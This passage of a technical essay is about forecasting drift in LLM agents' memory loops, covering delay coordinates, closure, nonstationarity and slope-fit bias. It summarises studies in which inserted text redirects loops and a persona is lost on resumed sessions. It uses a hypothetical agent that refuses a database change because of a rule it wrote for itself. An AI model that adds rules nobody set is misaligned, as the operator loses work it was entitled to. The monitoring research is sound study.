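Two agents both score 0.4. One scored 0.2 a cycle ago, so m must be 0.6 and its next score will be 0.5. The other scored 0.5, so m must be 0.3 and its next score will be 0.35. Predicting the next score therefore takes two successive scores, which are enough as long as m stays constant. A list of present and past measurements used in place of the full state is called a set of delay coordinates.

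Takens' theorem, which Floris Takens published in 1981, extends this idea to systems whose equations are unknown. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) gives the standard version, which requires the state to move within a smooth, bounded space of d dimensions, under a smooth rule that can also run backwards. For almost any smooth measurement, 2d + 1 successive values then identify the state uniquely, which means five values for a two-dimensional system.

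This can help even when a memory file has many dimensions, because a system often settles into a small part of its possible states, called an attractor. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) states the theorem for the attractor itself, so the number of values only has to be more than twice the attractor's dimension. If a loop's notes end up varying in only two ways, five caution scores might be enough, however long the file is.

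Memory loops don't meet the conditions of Takens's theorem. An update rule that summarises or deletes notes is irreversible, because it can turn two different files into the same file. *Inferring Coupling of Distributed Dynamical Systems via Transfer Entropy* (2016) notes that Takens later proved a similar result for irreversible rules. The lack of smoothness is harder to work around. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse an agent's behaviour, and a rating on a seven-point scale moves in jumps. The theorem is therefore a reason to try predicting from past scores, but it doesn't guarantee that this will work.

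### Noise in the scores and in the agent

The theorem also assumes no noise. Even a valid reconstruction can be fragile, because it may place very different states close together. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) gives additional conditions under which the reconstruction is stable.

In the two-score example, solving for the hidden value gives m = 2v(t) − v(t−1), where v(t) now stands for the later score. This calculation can amplify rating errors. If the later rating is 0.05 too high and the earlier one 0.05 too low, the estimate of m is 0.15 too high. Averaging several ratings of each memory file would reduce this error.

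Averaging can't remove the randomness in what the agent writes next. Ohkubo (2026), in *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems*, argues that past measurements of a random system recover the probabilities of its future values rather than one definite future, through quantities such as their average and spread. He describes part of the argument as non-rigorous and tests the idea on pairs of simple equations. Jaroslav Stark and colleagues have proved theorems for randomly driven systems. According to *From the Stochastic Embedding Sufficiency Theorem to a Superspace Diffusion Framework* (2026), these theorems show that suitable delay coordinates exist but provide no method for finding how many a given data set needs.

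The predictive view only requires recovering probabilities, since an operator may only need to know that an agent has a 30% chance of becoming too timid to act. But recovering them takes much more data than fitting a map on one score. If ratings fall into ten bands, a map on the present score has ten possible starting points, while a map on five successive scores has up to 100,000.

Some processes also have no exact cut-off for how much history matters. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) calls a chain k-lumpable if the last k values of the grouped process are enough to give the odds for the next, and notes that some chains don't have this property for any useful grouping. The example with A, B and C behaves this way if agents that leave C return to A or B with equal probability. The chance of moving up is 0.30 just after an agent returns and falls with every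 cycle it stays, so no fixed number of past scores gives it exactly. A good approximation is enough here, because the chance is 0.11 after six cycles without a move and never falls below 0.10.

### Tasks from outside

The agent's score also depends on what people ask it to do. The agent might write many stern notes during a week of risky deployments and none during a week of spelling corrections. *Inferring Coupling of Distributed Dynamical Systems via Transfer Entropy* includes a version of the embedding theorem for a system driven by a second, independent system. This suggests recording the type of task u and fitting v(t+1) = f(v(t), u(t)), with past scores added if necessary.

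The remedy works best when the tasks are independent of the agent, such as customers' questions arriving in random order. But the website agent creates some of its own work. If it carelessly deletes a folder, its next task may be to repair the checkout page, and what it learns from the repair changes its notes again. The condition of the website is then part of the feedback loop. Two agents with identical memory files and past scores could get different scores later because one has left an unnoticed fault in the website.

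### Notes that come back after a long time

Long-term memory is the hardest case for delay coordinates. Many agents keep a large store of notes, and the software retrieves only those that seem relevant to the current task. Suppose the website agent once wrote itself a note not to change the database's structure without the owner's approval. For 150 sessions nobody asks for such a change, and the note has no effect on the agent's behavior. Then a user requests one, the software retrieves the note, and the agent refuses.

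If the score measures behaviour, the note has had no effect on the last five scores, or even the last 50. If the score rates the whole store, the note has counted toward it all along, but a warning about refunds would have counted just as much. Either way, we can't tell from the scores which task will bring the note back.

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) defines a summary as informationally closed if the detailed system's complete past predicts the summary's future no better than the summary's own past does. This condition is weaker than the closure a one-number map needs, because the prediction can use every past score. The database note still violates it, because someone could predict the refusal by reading the store but not from the scores alone. The remedy is to add information about the text, such as a separate caution score for each kind of task.

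### Waiting for the details to fade

The other reply is that closure is never exact, but the error only has to be small. In the simplest case, text states with the same score have nearly the same transition odds. If agents in A moved to C with probability 0.29 and agents in B with probability 0.31, a single rate of 0.30 would be accurate enough for most purposes. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) shows how to quantify such errors. One can take a step in the reduced model and then translate the result into full states, or translate first and then take the step in the full model. The difference measures the reduction error, which is zero when the reduced model reproduces the dynamics exactly.

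A single rate can also work when A and B are very different, provided that agents don't stay in either for long. For example, the probabilities of moving to C could still be 0.1 from A and 0.5 from B, but with agents that fail to move ending the cycle in A or B with equal probability, wherever they began. The mix is then even after one cycle and stays even, so the rate is 0.30 from then on. A and B still fail Kemeny and Snell's test because they have different probabilities of moving to C, but the score behaves as a Markov chain if the agents start from an even mix. This is weak lumpability, which *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* defines as closure for at least one starting mix. Strong lumpability requires closure for every starting mix.

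The difference matters most when someone intervenes. *Software in the natural world* (2024) observes that the kind of closure weak lumpability provides can break down when a system departs from its usual long-run mix of states, while the stronger kind can't. Operators cause such departures whenever they restore an old self-description, delete part of a memory or copy notes from another agent. Tallam's restored agent had a careful self-description but memories of a user who wanted speed, a combination that might rarely arise without intervention. A map fitted to undisturbed sessions could therefore forecast those sessions well but fail after a repair, when an operator would most want a forecast.

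How quickly details fade depends on the update rule. Reflexion's small buffer soon drops old notes, although later reflections can copy their content. Other systems reduce the weight of old notes gradually. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a design that uses this formula for a note's weight:

w = exp(−(time since last retrieval / η)^κ)

Here η sets how long notes last and κ sets the shape of the decline. The software deletes or archives a note when its weight falls below a threshold. With η = 10 sessions, κ = 1 and a threshold of 0.2, it removes an unused note after about 16 sessions. This would help a low-dimensional map, because the details the map omits would last only a limited time.

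But the clock restarts each time a note is successfully retrieved. A note that the agent needs once every 15 sessions would never drop below 0.22, so it would stay in the store indefinitely while affecting only one session in 15. Lam and colleagues present a conceptual framework and don't test how predictable an agent with such a memory would be. Judging by the design alone, approximate closure is most likely with a small buffer that discards old notes and least likely with a permanent searchable store.

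### Checking whether history helps

Anyone with a log of scores can look for violations of closure without reading the memory files. They can fit one forecast of the next score from the present score alone and another from the present score and several earlier ones, then compare the errors on runs not used for fitting. If the score has closure, the earlier scores shouldn't improve the forecast. The regression by Dongre and colleagues predicts the change in divergence from its current value, so this test would add the previous turn's divergence to the equation.

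If the memory files are available, a third forecast can also use information from the text, such as the share of warnings that concern money. If past scores reduce the error and the text doesn't reduce it further, delay coordinates are a reasonable solution. If the text does reduce it further, it contains predictive information that can't be recovered from past scores, as with the database note.

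Past scores can also improve predictions for reasons unrelated to hidden memory. Suppose an agent's caution is steady at 0.6 but each rating is off by a random amount. The average of the last five ratings will then predict the next one better than the latest rating does, even though the agent's current underlying caution is enough to predict its next value. Rating every file several times reduces this effect. Tasks that come in streaks can have a similar effect, because a recent rise in the score may mean more risky work is coming. The forecast from the latest score and the forecast from past scores should therefore both include the type of task. Pooling different agents can also mislead. If one agent settles at 0.3 and another at 0.7, and both happen to be at 0.5, past scores improve the prediction because they distinguish the two agents.

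A log can also pass the test when the score lacks closure. If nobody requests a deletion during the recorded sessions, the agent with the money-only file and the agent with the general file could have the same scores throughout. Neither the history nor the text would then improve the forecast. The difference would appear at the first deletion request, whether it arose in normal use or an experimenter made it deliberately.

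## Whether the rule stays the same while the agent runs

Suppose an operator finds a score with at least approximate closure and fits a good map to the website agent's first 40 sessions. The map can forecast session 80 only if the agent still follows it then. A process is nonstationary if the rule governing it changes over time. Memory loops are prone to this because the text that builds up in them affects how the agent handles new text.

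### What changes during a run

At least six kinds of change can happen while an agent is running:

| Change | Example for the website agent | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| History grows until it reaches a limit | Each new note is a smaller share of what the agent reads, until old notes start to drop out | Gradual, then sudden |
| Retrieval | As the store grows, the software finds different notes for the same task | Irregular |
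| Compression | A half-page summary replaces a month of detailed notes | Sudden |
| New tasks | The owner moves the agent from spelling corrections to payments | Sudden or gradual |
| Model replacement | The provider puts a new model behind the same name | Sudden |
| Edits to the reflection instructions | "Write a lesson after each failure" becomes "after each task" | Sudden |

Only the new model changes F, the full rule for the text state. The other five change the text state or the tasks, which F already takes as inputs. But the simple map f takes only the score as input, so any of the six can change f. This happened in the A and B example in the previous section, where the chance of leaving a score fell although the odds in each text state stayed the same.

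An operator can test whether F has changed by loading an old copy of the text state and repeating an old task several times. If the new scores vary over the same range as the old ones, F is probably unchanged, and any shift in the agent's performance probably comes from the text or the tasks.

A growing history shows how an unchanged program can produce a changing map. Suppose the agent only appends notes, and its score is the average caution rating of all the notes so far. If the file holds t notes with an average of v(t), and the next note has a rating of n, the new average is

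v(t+1) = [t/(t+1)] × v(t) + [1/(t+1)] × n

The slope is 0.5 when the file holds one note, 0.9 when it holds nine and 0.99 when it holds 99, so each new note moves the score less. A map fitted to the first few notes would greatly overestimate the effect of the hundredth. If the software keeps only the latest 20 notes, the slowdown stops there, but the change in the average then also depends on the rating of the note that drops out.

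### A score that follows a moving target

Even a stable rule can produce a score that never settles. Suppose the rest of the stored text pulls the caution score towards a target m, and m rises by 0.02 per step because the store of incident reports keeps growing:

v(t+1) = 0.8v(t) + 0.2m(t)

If m stopped rising, the score would approach it, closing a fifth of the gap at each step. At every instant, then, the rule has a stable fixed point at m with a slope of 0.8. But the fixed point moves on before the score gets there. With both starting at 0.3:

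| Step | Target m | Score v | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.411 | 0.089 |
| 20 | 0.700 | 0.601 | 0.099 |
| 30 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |

Each step multiplies the gap between the score and its target by 0.8 and adds 0.02. The gap levels off at 0.1. At that point the score rises by a fifth of the gap, or 0.02, per step, which is as fast as the target moves. In general, the final gap is the target's speed divided by 1 minus the slope.

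Someone who had only the later scores would fit v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.02. This line has a slope of 1 and no fixed point, so it wrongly suggests that nothing pulls the score back after a disturbance. If the operator lowered the score by 0.2 at step 20, the agent would make up about half of the loss within three steps, relative to the path it would otherwise have taken.

The example also shows that one kind of forecast can still be correct when the rule changes. If two copies of this agent start at 0.1 and 0.9 and have the same rising target, they are less than 0.09 apart after ten steps. An operator could correctly predict that the copies will become alike without knowing where either will end up.

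### The same text under different update rules

Kaplanski's experiments directly test how much the update rule matters. They come from a single-author preprint and mostly use GPT-4o-mini, with some repeats on another small OpenAI model. He compared loops that ran under different rules but didn't switch the rule during a run, so any claim about what would happen after a switch is an inference.

Besides append and replace, he used a dialogue rule, which stores each output as a labelled turn by one of two speakers. In the main experiment, a model continued a text for 30 steps under the append rule. At step 15 he inserted 20 to 400 tokens of text from a late stage of another run (a token is about three quarters of an English word), with 200 runs for each amount. He then embedded the last 4,000 characters of each run's history and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters.

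With 400 tokens of added text, 67% of runs finished in a different cluster from a matching undisturbed run. Since pairs of undisturbed runs also differed about 35% of the time, the added text accounts for only about 32 percentage points. Sampling noise alone may also separate two copies of an agent, so an operator who sees them diverge can't conclude from that alone that one is following a new rule.

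Kaplanski also measured escape. A run escapes if it changes cluster as soon as the added text arrives and finishes outside its original cluster. When the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters of history, he reports that about 36% of runs escaped at 400 tokens. When it kept the full history, 53% escaped at 400 tokens, and the rate levelled off at 75–80% from 1,500 tokens. He didn't test 1,500 tokens with the 12,000-character limit, so the fair comparison is between the two rates at 400 tokens.

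He concludes that the limit protects the loop by removing the added text 10 to 15 steps after it arrives. His own numbers fit this explanation poorly, because the runs that changed cluster at once finished outside the original cluster about equally often with clipping and with full history. In his breakdown of the clipped runs at 400 tokens, 69 of 200 changed cluster at once, and 56 of those 69 (81%) finished outside. With full history, 68% changed cluster at once, and 78% of those finished outside. The 56 clipped runs are also only 28% of the 200, lower than the 36% he gives elsewhere.

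The difference appeared as soon as the text was added. Kaplanski estimates that the history was then about 10,000 characters long, so another 400 tokens, or roughly 1,600 characters, would still have fitted within the limit. Clipping is therefore very unlikely to have caused the difference, because it would not yet have begun. The difference could have arisen if he fitted the clusters separately in the two experiments. The limit may still matter in longer runs, once clipping has removed the added text, but these figures don't establish how much.

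A second comparison gives clearer evidence that the update rule matters. Kaplanski either stored the added text in the loop or showed it to the model for one step and then stored only the model's own output. At 200 tokens, with 50 runs per condition, these shares finished in a different cluster from the undisturbed run:

| Loop | Added text stored | Added text shown once |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, append rule | 70% | 36% |
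| Paraphrase the text, replace rule | 98% | 18% |

The 98% is almost automatic, because under the replace rule the added text becomes the entire text state. The two loops also had different instructions, so the rows differ in more than the update rule. But within each row the model and instruction are the same, and what the software stores makes a large difference. An agent that normally appends notes but occasionally rewrites its whole file could therefore be much more sensitive to a misleading sentence during a rewrite than between rewrites.

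The effect of added text can also depend on when it arrives. In a dialogue loop, 80 tokens of unrelated text changed the final cluster in 72% of runs when added at step 5, 78% at step 15 and 52% at step 25. Kaplanski interprets the drop at step 25 as the loop becoming harder to redirect. However, text added at step 25 had only four steps to take effect before the final measurement, compared with 14 for text added at step 15. In the continuation loop, 200 tokens from another run changed the final cluster in 60%, 54% and 62% of runs at the same three steps, with no clear trend.

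### When software compresses the history

Compression is a likely cause of a sudden change in f, because it replaces much of the text state at once. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change in 57 real work sessions donated by 29 people. The sessions ran in Claude Code or OpenAI's equivalent, Codex CLI. They were mostly programming sessions and together included 169 compressions.

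At various points in each session, the researchers gave a model a copy of the history, asked it a question, and then discarded the copy so the question never became part of the session. A typical question was what the model's favourite programming language was. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual style of an assistant, which disclaims personal preferences. The researchers then asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and subtracted the real-history rating from the filler rating.

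This gap averaged 0.165 points across the sessions. It changed by an average of −0.03 from before a compression to after it, within the ±0.08 that Ding and colleagues had chosen in advance as too small to matter. The gap was already present at the first measurement, about a tenth of the way through a session, and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects. For this score, forecasting no further change after the first tenth of a session might work about as well as using a fitted map.

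This result supports using simple forecasts, but it is weak evidence that compression leaves the rule unchanged. The margin of 0.08 is generous, at about half the average gap. An average change near zero can also hide increases and decreases that cancel out. In the session that the researchers studied most closely, compression increased the gap about as often as it reduced it. The size of the gap also depends on the judge, and the sign of the average differed among five families of judges. Finally, the tested models were often reading histories that other models had produced, so this tests how models respond to a long history rather than how a model responds to its own text.

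Even a steady score wouldn't show that the rule had stayed the same. Take the map f(v) = 0.5 + s(v − 0.5), which has a fixed point at 0.5 for any slope s. Suppose a compression raises s from 0.8 to 1.2. An agent at exactly 0.5 stays there, so its score is the same before and after. But a disturbance of 0.05, which would have shrunk to about 0.02 in five steps before the compression, now grows to about 0.12. To detect the change, an experimenter would have to disturb the agent both before and after the compression and compare how the score changed afterwards.

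The instructions had a much clearer effect, and a few sentences in the right place can change a score more than compressing a long history does. Ding and colleagues inserted a single exchange of about 78 tokens, in which they reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it a short answer format. Ratings then rose close to the maximum on nearly all the models.

### A fixed rule that looks as if it changed

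Errors in rewritten notes can appear, disappear and return while the software stays the same. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, studied small agents that rewrite a short memory after every action:

new memory = F(subtask, old memory, last action, new observation)

In one episode of a text-based science task, the agent's memory contained two false claims. It placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, although the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. One update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, even though the new observation contradicted both. The claim about the pot remained through several more updates, became ambiguous and eventually disappeared without an explicit correction. The location later became wrong again.

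The memory became more accurate and then less accurate, probably because some part of the agent's input differed between the steps. A change in the rule is a less likely explanation, because the pot and the agent's location stayed the same and training had finished. Sampling noise is also unlikely, because the researchers' standard evaluation settings pick the most probable next word every time. If the input did differ, closure failed, since a memory with the right location could lead to either a right or a wrong memory.

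Choi and colleagues chose this episode after looking at the results, so it shows that errors can persist and return but not how often they do. They also describe when early differences fade. An update is contractive if it always brings two different memories closer together. If two copies of the agent receive identical inputs, and every update shrinks the difference between their memories by at least some fixed factor, the effect of their different starting memories dies away. This is the slope rule applied to the whole memory, and it explains why the two copies with a moving target became alike.

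Errors don't necessarily fade when updates are contractive. If the model tends to write that the pot is full, such updates could bring every copy of the agent to the same false claim. Real copies also rarely receive identical inputs for long, because a false note changes what the agent does and therefore what it observes next.

One experiment tried to train contraction into an agent by penalising it whenever a change in the old memory caused a larger change in its internal representation of the new one. On unfamiliar science tasks, the average score rose from 45.2 to 48.6. When the agent was instead trained to predict rewards, the score rose to 49.0, so the improvement isn't specific to contraction. The experiment didn't measure whether either method made errors less persistent.

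### A change that leaves the conversation intact

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 under the name Paul. In February 2026, after a series of automated messages prompting it to check for work, the agent stopped answering as Paul. It referred to Paul as someone else and told its user that it couldn't send messages on the chat service they were using at that moment.

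His first explanation was that repeated automated messages had gradually displaced the persona, which is the kind of slow movement towards an attractor that an iterated map describes. He tested this explanation in 46 trials that kept the persona instructions in place, including an exact replay of the incident, and none reproduced the failure.

The cause was in the software around the model, which added the persona to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) when a session started but not when it resumed. In a logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history remained intact.

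Fraile Navarro then varied both the system prompt and the number of automated exchanges. When the persona was missing on resumed turns, 37 of 40 sessions failed. When the software sent it every time, none of 20 did. The number of automated exchanges made no consistent difference:

| Automated exchanges before the user's message | Failures without the persona instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
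| 3 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 |

Both the standing instructions and the recent history affected which identity the agent used. Restoring the persona instructions prevented the failure in all 10 sessions. Replacing the automated exchanges with a detailed conversation with a person also prevented it: the agent didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions.

A map fitted to the visible conversation would have missed all this. It could have matched the agent's early behaviour closely and then failed at the first resumed turn, with nothing in the transcript to explain why. The failure could also be hard to detect from the agent's behaviour. When Fraile Navarro removed the name Paul from the user's message, ten agents without the persona instructions showed no obvious confusion about who they were, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked.

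These results come from one model and one incident, although developers have reported similar losses of instructions in other agent software. The results concern an assigned persona and don't show that an agent's caution or honesty would change in the same way.

### Adding the changing quantity to the state

In many of these cases, defenders of the predictive view can reasonably reply that if a measurable quantity changes the rule, the modeller can include it in the state. Fraile Navarro recommends something similar when he says that system prompts and session restoration are "part of the agent's behavioural state". If s is 1 when the persona instructions are present and 0 when they are missing, the map becomes v(t+1) = f(v(t), s(t)), which is a fixed rule with two inputs.

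In the moving-target example, the extended map has two lines:

v(t+1) = 0.8v(t) + 0.2m(t)

m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.02

Neither line changes over time, and together they forecast the score exactly. They have no joint fixed point, which is correct, because the score never settles. If nobody can measure m, past scores can take its place. Substituting the second line into the first gives

v(t+1) = 1.8v(t) − 0.8v(t−1) + 0.004

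This works as long as m keeps rising by 0.02 per step. If the store of incident reports stops growing, the constant is wrong and the modeller has to refit it.

Whether the method works depends on what is changing. The number of lines in a notes file, the type of task and the presence of a system prompt are all easy to record. The reminders that Dongre and colleagues inserted at certain turns would also be easy to include, by fitting one line to turns with a reminder and another to the rest. But each addition requires more data, as adding past scores does. For example, tracking four types of task and two settings of the system prompt multiplies the number of possible starting points by eight.

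A model's version is just as easy to record but less useful. The operator can use it to keep separate maps for models the agent has already used, but not to predict how a new model will behave.

Edits to the reflection instructions are even harder to model, because no single number represents everything that new wording might change. An operator can use a label to distinguish two known versions, but an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions, as Ng and colleagues' simulated agents rewrite their profiles, may produce a version that no earlier data cover. Adding the full wording to the state would solve this in principle, but the map would no longer be low-dimensional.

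### Treating the rule as fixed for a while

The other reply is to accept that the rule changes and use each map only briefly. In the moving-target example, suppose the operator knows the correct rule at step 10 but assumes that m will stay at 0.5. The forecast is exact for the next step, then too low by 0.01 after three steps, 0.03 after five and 0.11 after ten. The map is therefore useful for a few sessions but misleading for longer plans.

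The current fixed point estimates the score best when the score settles much faster than the rule changes, as with the slowly changing hidden memory in the full-state view. If m rose by only 0.001 per step, the score would trail it by 0.005, and the fixed point would be a good estimate. When m rises by 0.02 per step, the score trails it by 0.1, so the estimate is much worse.

A short window also contains little data. With ordinary random noise and a true slope of 0.8, ten successive scores determine the slope only to within roughly ±0.4, which doesn't rule out a slope of 1. A hundred scores would narrow this to about ±0.12, but at 0.02 per step the target would move by 2 in that time, twice the length of the scale.

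Running copies in parallel can help, because twenty copies that run for five steps each provide as many transitions as one run of 100 steps, and the target moves by only 0.1 while they run. This works only if the operator can save the text state, reproduce the tasks and keep the copies from affecting the live website.

Sudden changes need different treatment, because a window that includes one mixes data from two rules. If the provider replaces the model after session 40, a line fitted to sessions 31 to 50 may describe neither model. The operator should instead start a new fit using only the sessions after the replacement. This is easy if the software records every change of model, system prompt and update rule, but much harder if a provider changes the model or a resumed session loses its instructions without notice.

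Both methods work poorly for an agent that rewrites its own reflection instructions every few sessions, because the rule may change before the score has settled and the operator may have no simple measure of what changed. A fitted map might still predict the next session reasonably well, but its fixed point would be a poor guide to the agent's long-run behaviour.

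## What short runs can show about dimension and convergence

A short run gives the rule little time to change, but the data can often suggest a pull towards a fixed point, or a path through only two dimensions, when neither exists. The moving-target example had the opposite problem, since the fitted line showed no pull on the score although there was one.

The usual way to catch this mistake is to compare the run with a random walk, a path made of independent random steps. For a caution score v, the walk is v(t+1) = v(t) + noise, an iterated map with slope 1. Nothing draws the score back after a disturbance, so there is no attractor. A memory file would behave this way if each session changed it by a random amount in a random direction, regardless of what it already contained.

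### Why a random walk looks two-dimensional

An embedding can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so drawing a loop's path on a page requires reducing each embedding to two numbers. Principal component analysis does this by finding the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Even if the first two components of a 50-step run account for 76% of the variance and the path plotted on them is a smooth curve, two numbers may not capture most of what the loop does.

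A random walk produces the same pattern, with most of its variance in the first few principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that component k of a long walk has a 6/(π²k²) share of the variance, provided that the steps use far more directions than there are steps. The first three components therefore have 61%, 15% and 7%. The formula closely matched a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Even with only 50 positions, the first two shares are 61% and 15%.

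In a random walk, each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so two positions differ only by the steps between them. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles, so the squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps separating them. The beginning and end of the run are therefore farthest apart, and the first principal component separates them. The second component separates the middle of the run from both ends. Along component k, the walk follows a cosine wave with k half-cycles, whose variance is proportional to 1/k². Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

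A clean plot could come from a loop that really has two dimensions, or equally from one wandering through thousands. A loop that had settled would give a messier plot. If 50 texts varied independently around a fixed centre in many dimensions, each component would account for only about 2% of the variance.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks with a pull towards a centre, in which each step multiplies the distance from the centre by 1 − α and adds noise. A walk that starts at the centre looks like one without the pull for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. The first toy map has a slope of 0.8, so α is 0.2 and the pull shows after about three steps. With a slope of 0.99, it takes about 50 steps, so a 50-step run could easily miss it.

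After that, the walk stays at a nearly constant distance from the centre and almost never returns to it, because the random displacements in many dimensions rarely all cancel at once. Tacheny's attractors are averages of embeddings, so for the same reason a loop can be pulled towards one without ever producing a text close to it.

These results come from mathematics and from neural networks in training, not from memory loops. The real network in the study, an image-recognition system called ResNet-50, followed a path during training that looked almost identical to a random walk, apart from a larger first component, even though training reduces the network's errors. A loop whose plot matches a random walk may therefore still have a direction that the plot doesn't show.

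### How many dimensions 50 steps can reveal

A researcher could instead estimate the attractor's dimension directly, which would be useful because the number of past scores needed to replace the full state depends on it. A common method uses the correlation sum, which *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm* (Grassberger, 2007) defines as the fraction of pairs of points closer together than a distance r. Halving r halves this fraction if the points fill a line, quarters it if they fill a surface, and divides it by 2^d if they fill d dimensions. The researcher measures how fast the fraction falls as r shrinks and solves for d.

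A short run has too few pairs of points to measure a high dimension. Fifty points form 1,225 pairs, so the smallest nonzero fraction of pairs closer than r is 1/1,225. To check that this fraction falls at a steady rate as r shrinks, the researcher needs to vary r by a factor of about ten. In d dimensions, this divides the fraction by 10^d. The fraction can't fall by more than a factor of 1,225, so the estimate of d can't exceed about 3.1. *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1992) gives the limit for N points as about 2 log₁₀ N, or 3.4 for 50 steps. This figure is slightly higher because it approximates the number of pairs as N².

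If an agent's notes varied in 30 independent ways, the method would still return an estimate of about 3 or less from a short run, so a low estimate doesn't show that the loop is low-dimensional. Longer runs raise this limit very slowly, to 5 with 300 steps and to 10 with 100,000.

An estimate below the limit can also be misleading. In a random walk with many dimensions, two positions are within r step lengths of each other only if fewer than about r² steps separate them. The fraction of close pairs therefore grows roughly as r², and the method gives a dimension of about 2 however many dimensions the walk has.

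The standard precaution is to ignore pairs of positions that are close in time. But if a researcher ignores pairs up to 10 steps apart in a 50-position walk, the remaining distances run only from about 3.3 to 7 step lengths. That range is far too narrow to estimate a dimension, though having no estimate is less misleading than an estimate of 2.

### A pull that isn't there

The predictive view relies most on fitted lines of the form v(t+1) = a + b × v(t), where a slope b between −1 and 1 means that the score settles. Such a fit tends to find a pull even in a random walk. The smallest example is a score that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at random, three times. These are the four paths that begin with a step up:

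| Steps | Scores | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Up, up, down | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Up, down, up | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1 |
| Up, down, down | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 |

The paths that begin with a step down are mirror images of those that begin with a step up, and have the same fitted slopes. All eight paths are equally likely, so the average fitted slope is 0, although the true slope is 1.

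The error arises because the fit compares each score with the run's own average, which includes later scores. Any scores after the run's highest must be lower than it, and the reverse holds for the lowest. High scores therefore tend to come before falls and low scores before rises, as they would if something pulled the score towards the middle.

For a random walk, the average error in the slope is exactly −1/2 times the average of S/D. S is the sum of the squares of all steps except the last. Leaving out the last score, D is the sum of the other scores' squared distances from their mean. Both are positive, so the average error is always negative. In the three-step example, S/D is 1 for the first two paths and 3 for the other two, so the average error is −1. For 20 steps with normally distributed noise, the formula gives an average slope of about 0.77. Taken at face value, this would mean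 a pull that closes nearly a quarter of the gap at each step, slightly stronger than the pull in the first toy map.

Maurice Kendall published an approximation for this kind of error in 1954. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give the average error as about −(1 + 3b)/n, where b is the true slope and n is the number of observations. With b = 0.8 and n = 20, the average fitted slope would be about 0.63. For a random walk, where b = 1, the formula would give 0.80, but it assumes a process that fluctuates around a fixed average, which a random walk doesn't do. Kiviet and Phillips (2003), in *Moment approximation for least squares estimators in dynamic regression models*, warn that approximations of this type are of limited use when the slope is close to 1.

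Most of the error comes from estimating the centre. In *Asymptotic Moments of Autoregressive Estimators with a Near Unit Root*, Hansen (2014) calculated the error for a line fitted without an intercept to a walk that starts at zero. The error is about −1.78/n for n steps, which makes the average fitted slope 0.91 at 20 steps.

Errors in the ratings strengthen the false pull, because a rating that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. *On the Exact Moments of Non-Standard Asymptotic Distributions in Non Stationary Autoregressions* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 1995) gives formulas that can be used to calculate this effect for long runs fitted without an intercept. If the rating errors have the same variance as the agent's real steps, the fit's average error grows about fourfold, from −1.78/n to −7.34/n.

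This matters for the eight-turn conversations of Dongre and colleagues. Random walks with seven transitions have an average fitted slope of about 0.47 when each run is fitted separately, so they would usually meet the criterion for a restoring force used by Dongre and colleagues. The slopes reported for the conversations are much lower, from −0.05 down to −1.44, so slope bias alone is unlikely to explain the results.

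### Testing and correcting the slope

Dickey and Fuller (1979) worked out how the estimated slope behaves when the true slope is 1 and used this to build what is now called a unit-root test. *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root* (1981) added a joint test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, with thresholds for small samples. With 25 observations, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would report a pull if the estimated slope were about 1.7 standard errors below 1, while the unit-root test for a line with an intercept requires about 3.0.

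The stricter threshold prevents many false discoveries but misses many real pulls. At 20 steps, the fitted slope averages about 0.63 when the true slope is 0.8, and about 0.77 when there is no pull. Single estimates vary by more than the difference between these averages, so we can't reliably distinguish the two cases from one short run. In simulations by Sørbye and colleagues, which covered slopes from −0.95 to 0.95, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 0.23 at 15 observations and 0.16 at 30.

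Sørbye and colleagues offer a correction based on millions of simulated series. With 15 observations, it moves any estimate above 0.5 to nearly 1, so a fitted slope of 0.6 is compatible with hardly any pull. The correction removes almost all of the average error but makes the estimates more variable, and at 15 observations the typical total error rises slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286.

Some statisticians reject the correction. Marcet and Jarocinski (2020) point out that a Bayesian who starts out considering all slopes equally plausible should centre their conclusion on the uncorrected estimate. The bias is an average over possible runs with a true slope of 1, but the operator has one estimate and wants to know which true slopes are plausible. The dispute makes little practical difference for a short run. An estimate of 0.77 from 20 steps has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so a true slope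 of 1 remains plausible even without the correction.

### Telling a real pull from a false one

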